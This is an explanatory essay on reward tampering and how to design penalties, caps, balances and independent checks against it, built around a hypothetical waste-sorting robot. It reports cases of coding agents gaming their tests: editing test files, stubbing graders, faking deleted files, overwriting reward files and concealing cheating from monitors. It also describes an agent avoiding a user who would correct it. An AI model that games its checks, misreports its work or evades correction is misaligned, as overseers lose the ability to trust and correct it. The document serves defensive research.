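Under the signed penalty, scale errors average out and each hidden kilogram reduces the reward by exactly λ. But the robot earns 20 points by letting 10 kg of waste bypass the intake scale, because the ledger then shows more waste leaving than arriving.

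The absolute penalty removes this bonus, but it deducts an average of 3.9 points per period from an honest robot for errors in the scales. It also fails to deter small losses, because a hidden kilogram or two often offsets a random error in the other direction. The robot gains by hiding up to about 3.6 kg, and gains most by hiding 1.7 kg. Raising λ to 10 would reduce the most rewarding amount to 0.3 kg, but also raise the honest robot's average penalty to 19.5 points. As with a biased scale, this penalty gives even an honest robot a reason to falsify readings.

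The thresholded penalty deducts only 0.6 points from an honest robot, but a robot can still gain by hiding up to about 3.8 kg. A robot that hid 2 kg in each of 50 periods would hide 100 kg. To catch this, the designers could also penalize the running total, which nuclear inspectors use to detect slow thefts. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of only about 17 kg over 50 periods.

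A reasonable compromise is to penalize positive residuals and investigate negative ones. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, each hidden kilogram adds at least λ/2 to the average penalty, so hiding doesn't increase the robot's average reward when λ is at least 2c. An honest robot would lose about 2 points per period. Without the investigations, the robot could let 10 kg bypass the intake scale and then hide another 10 kg with no penalty.

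### How large the charge has to be

These formulas apply when hidden waste always shows up in the residual. If it shows up only with probability p, hiding a kilogram changes the average score by c − pλ, so λ has to be at least c/p.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical agent that earns reward for each paperclip a sensor counts. Alarms protect the sensor and the agent's computer. If an alarm detects a breach, the agent receives a penalty of β times the most it could gain by tampering. If a plan to tamper has a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, Holtman suggests setting β to 200. The average penalty is then 0.01 × 200 = 2 times the largest possible gain.

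Very large penalties cause problems. If hidden waste shows up only 1% of the time, λ has to be at least 100, and an honest robot would lose 500 points when a scale was off by 5 kg. Holtman warns that a very high β gives the agent a reason to build defenses around the guarded areas, which wastes resources and might endanger bystanders. *Fixed or just hidden?* adds that a penalty can remove concealed cheating only if the monitor flags that cheating more often than it flags honest work. In the paper's main example, the penalty must be more than 8.7 times the reward. Developers can't calculate the right penalty from the monitor's flags alone, because they can't tell from the flags how much cheating the monitor misses.

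Experiments with language models suggest that strong penalties can reduce cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect cheating from the internal states of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, while it wrote code. When they used the classifiers' scores as a strong penalty in reinforcement learning, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. But their prompts had encouraged the model to take shortcuts. With a neutral prompt and tests it couldn't edit, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

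A penalty can also lower a detector's score without fixing the behavior. *Fixed or just hidden?* reanalyzes an earlier study in which researchers trained coding models to pass one visible test, withheld the remaining tests, and penalized the models when a detector signaled deception. In the table, a large gap means a model's pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above its pass rate on all the tests.

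| Size of penalty | Runs with a large gap |
|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Larger penalties helped, but the detector's scores did not reliably show which models had improved. Of the 119 penalized runs that ended with a low score, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points. A low residual could mislead the robot's designers in the same way.

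The closest test of λ itself is Osei's cleaning gridworld, where the penalty made hiding a patch of dirt a net loss of 1 point. According to Osei, the penalized agent still ended the episode holding a patch it had never delivered, and so incurred the penalty once. Making hiding unprofitable doesn't guarantee that training will find the best alternative.

Designers could also adjust the size of the penalty automatically. *IR³* (2026) proposes raising λ while the estimated reward from cheating is above a ceiling and lowering it once cheating is under control. The sorting robot's designers would not have to guess λ, but this method would rely on the same scales. If the robot learned to falsify their readings, the residual would fall and so would λ.

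### Capping the gain from tampering

An agent that can alter its own score has no natural limit on what it can gain. In Holtman's example, the agent might set the paperclip count to a number as large as 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so even a 1% chance of success would make the attempt attractive. Holtman's solution is to cap the reward at a high estimate of what the agent could produce honestly:

reward = min(M, paperclips counted).

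If M is 5,000 and the agent already makes 4,000 paperclips per time step, tampering can gain it at most another 1,000. Tampering still takes the same amount of time and materials away from making paperclips. M may need updating as production methods improve, so Holtman suggests letting people revise it while the agent runs.

A balance can set a tighter cap without an estimate. If 100 kg of waste arrived, the robot can't have sorted more than that, whatever the bin scale reads, though this cap is only as reliable as the intake scale.

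A cap doesn't prevent hiding or fix other flaws in a score. *CyberChainBench* caps an agent's score for exploiting a smart contract at 1, which the agent reaches by matching the profit of a reference attack. The cap didn't stop agents from collecting points with empty contracts in an early version, which gave 0.3 points for any code that compiled.

### Inputs, code and feedback

A balance can expose some falsified inputs, but it doesn't protect the code that calculates the reward or the feedback that shapes it. Everitt and Hutter propose different remedies for each kind of tampering:

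| Target | What the robot does | Effect on the residual | Everitt and Hutter's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Presses on a scale | Changes, unless something offsets the false weight | Base the reward on the agent's beliefs |
| Code | Rewrites the formula for the score | None | Have the agent judge its plans by its current formula |
| Feedback | Persuades a supervisor to write off missing waste | None, but it no longer costs points | Learn the reward in a way that the agent can't influence |

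A balance works best against falsified inputs when the robot makes mistakes. Roger and colleagues note that a failed attempt to tamper with several measurements might leave clear signs of interference, while a completely successful one leaves none. If the robot hides 10 kg and presses on the bin scale with a force of 16 kg, the residual averages −6 kg and usually triggers an alarm. If it pressed with a force of exactly 10 kg, the tampering could not be detected without another scale.

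Everitt and Hutter's remedy for falsified inputs is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs, which requires no extra scale. If the robot pushes waste under the machine, it may still know where the waste is, so a belief-based reward would penalize the hidden waste. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers are a small step in this direction because they use a model's internal states, but they detect cheating rather than what the model believes about the world. A balance requires no access to the agent's beliefs, so designers can use it with agents they can't interpret.

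To protect the code, Everitt and Hutter would have the agent evaluate all its plans with its current reward function. If the robot rewrote its formula and then did nothing, the belt would stay full, and the current formula gives a full belt a low score. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the reward it actually receives, so it may have an incentive to rewrite the formula.

This remedy has two versions, which behave differently when the current reward function is wrong. Everitt and Hutter compare them in a gridworld where the function initially rewards rocks, although the user wants diamonds. One agent considers that a new function would change its later choices, so it avoids the user, who would correct the function, and gathers rocks. The other plans as if its function will never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds once the function is corrected.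 The result assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world, and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

One option is to treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal, so that the agent gains nothing by manipulating the feedback. The designers then have to specify correctly how feedback relates to the goal. Another option is to use the feedback that the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. If the supervisor would not have written off the 10 kg without the robot's persuasion, the 10 kg would still count against the robot. Everitt and Hutter warn that both options can require a lot of computation.

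### Counting tests, files and records

The sorting robot's tampering is hypothetical, but coding agents already interfere with the tests and programs that grade them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) collects documented cases, including one in which a model replaced the grading program with a stub that accepted every submission. In the benchmark ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Agents did so by editing the tests or changing how the programming language compares values.

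*LEGO-RL* (2026) trains coding agents by reinforcement learning. Before it had defenses, agents edited test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, and read the project's history, which can contain the answer, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. The system now withholds the tests until grading and undoes any changes to them. These rates come from one base model and may not apply to others.

Software is harder to balance than waste because nothing conserves it. The waste under the sorting robot's machine still exists, while a deleted file may leave no trace. Evaluators therefore need a record of what existed before the agent started, stored where it can't change it. They could count several things:

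| What evaluators count | What should balance | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Declared = passed + failed + skipped | A test rewritten so that it always passes |
| Files | Files before + files created = files after + authorized deletions | A file replaced by a fake with the same name |
| Database records | Records before + records added = records after + authorized deletions | A record overwritten with false values |

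At least one benchmark for coding agents already includes a balance of this kind. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives an agent no reward for a step if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, so the agent can't pass by stopping the tests from running.

When the designers attacked their own early graders, they found tricks that such a count would miss. In one attack, they planted a fake test runner that reported every test as passing, so the number of results could still match the number declared. In another, a background process set the reward file to 1 regardless of the results. The final grader uses its own test runner and sends the score through a channel that the agent can't write to.

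An agent trained with *Tmax* (2026), a method for training models to use a command line, accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, noting in its reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. The run still scored 0, but a check of the number and names of the files would have passed even though their contents were gone.

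Evaluators can catch substitutions like this by storing a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) of each original file. Replacing a document with a placeholder would change its hash. This works for tests and source documents, which the agent has no reason to change, but not for the code it is supposed to edit.

Evaluators can also score the agent's work outside the environment where the agent produced it. *One to More, More to One* (2026) copies the agent's code changes into a separate environment and runs tests that the evaluators control, so edited tests and leftover processes can't affect the score. If an agent retrieves the answer from outside, the run scores zero but still counts toward the average, because dropping such runs could make an agent that often cheats look better than it is.

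The tests themselves need calibration. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) requires each test suite to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code, just as a scale should read zero when empty and 10 kg under a 10 kg weight. This catches suites that pass everything, but checking two versions of the code can't show how a suite will treat every other program.

Keeping records out of the agents' reach also helped in the ExploitGym incident. Some agents wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would check transcripts of their actions. *Fixed or just hidden?* reports that investigators found disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

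### Objections

Many goals, such as giving good advice or writing clear code, have no conserved quantity. A balance can still protect the countable part of a task while another measure covers the rest. *CyberChainBench* does this by multiplying two results, so an agent earns nothing unless it blocks the attack and legitimate transactions still work.

The other measure still has to be good, and it often isn't. *Tmax* used GPT-5.6 Sol to review 14,601 of its training tasks, and the model rated the checks in 76.4% of them too weak to verify the full result. Making a balance more exact doesn't fix this. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained a model to predict the motion of a simulated two-link arm and penalized predictions that violated physical constraints. The violations shrank, but long-range predictions didn't become more accurate.

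The reward also doesn't penalize harm that the ledger doesn't record. The robot could damage a motor or knock over a shelf to avoid losing a kilogram of waste, and a higher λ gives it more reason to do so. Designers can add accounts for energy, repairs and injuries, but each account needs its own measurements, and designers would have to avoid gaps and double counting. Osei's identity is exact only because each patch of dirt that leaves the sensor's view has one of three fates, and Osei warns that the identity may not hold in environments without this property.

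A more serious objection is that a penalty on the residual may teach the agent to corrupt the meters. Designers can respond by keeping one check out of training. *Fixed or just hidden?* proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that is better at catching concealed cheating. If κ is the share of runs with concealed cheating, and the two monitors catch it with probabilities d and d′, the independent monitor should flag a larger share of runs by

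(d′ − d)κ.

Suppose the robot hides waste in 20% of periods. The scales used in training detect the hidden waste 10% of the time, while unannounced searches under the machine detect it 60% of the time. The scales then raise an alarm in 2% of periods and searches find waste in 12%. If neither check raises false alarms, this gap of 10 percentage points shows that the robot is still hiding waste. The comparison fails if the robot can tell when a search is coming, or if the tricks that get past the scales also get past the searchers.

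Finally, penalizing an agent for discrepancies discourages it from reporting them. People respond to similar incentives, and a 2000 review cited in *Fixed or just hidden?* estimated that 50–96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported. In FinBalance, feedback about unbalanced accounts made language models more likely to overlook contradictory documents, even without a penalty.

The designers can reduce this problem by penalizing a loss less if the robot reports it. With c = 1 and λ = 2, the penalty for dropping 10 kg under the machine could be 10 points if the robot reports the loss and 20 if the balance reveals it. The penalty for a reported loss shouldn't be lower than c per kilogram, or the robot would gain by dropping waste and reporting it. Someone also has to check a sample of the reports, because the robot could throw waste somewhere more harmful and report it as lost under the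 machine.

Agents' own reports are too unreliable to accept without checks. When coding agents in *Multi-step SWE* reported finishing a step and mentioned no problems, Zeng and colleagues' graders still failed the work 57% of the time.

The timing of the incentive may matter as well. *Fixed or just hidden?* simulates a single neural network that earns a reward for honestly reporting that a task can't be solved. When this reward was introduced together with the penalty for cheating, reports failed to replace concealed cheating by the end of training in about half the runs with one training method and in all the runs with another. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs. The robot's designers should therefore offer the lower charge for reported losses from the beginning, before the robot learns to hide them.
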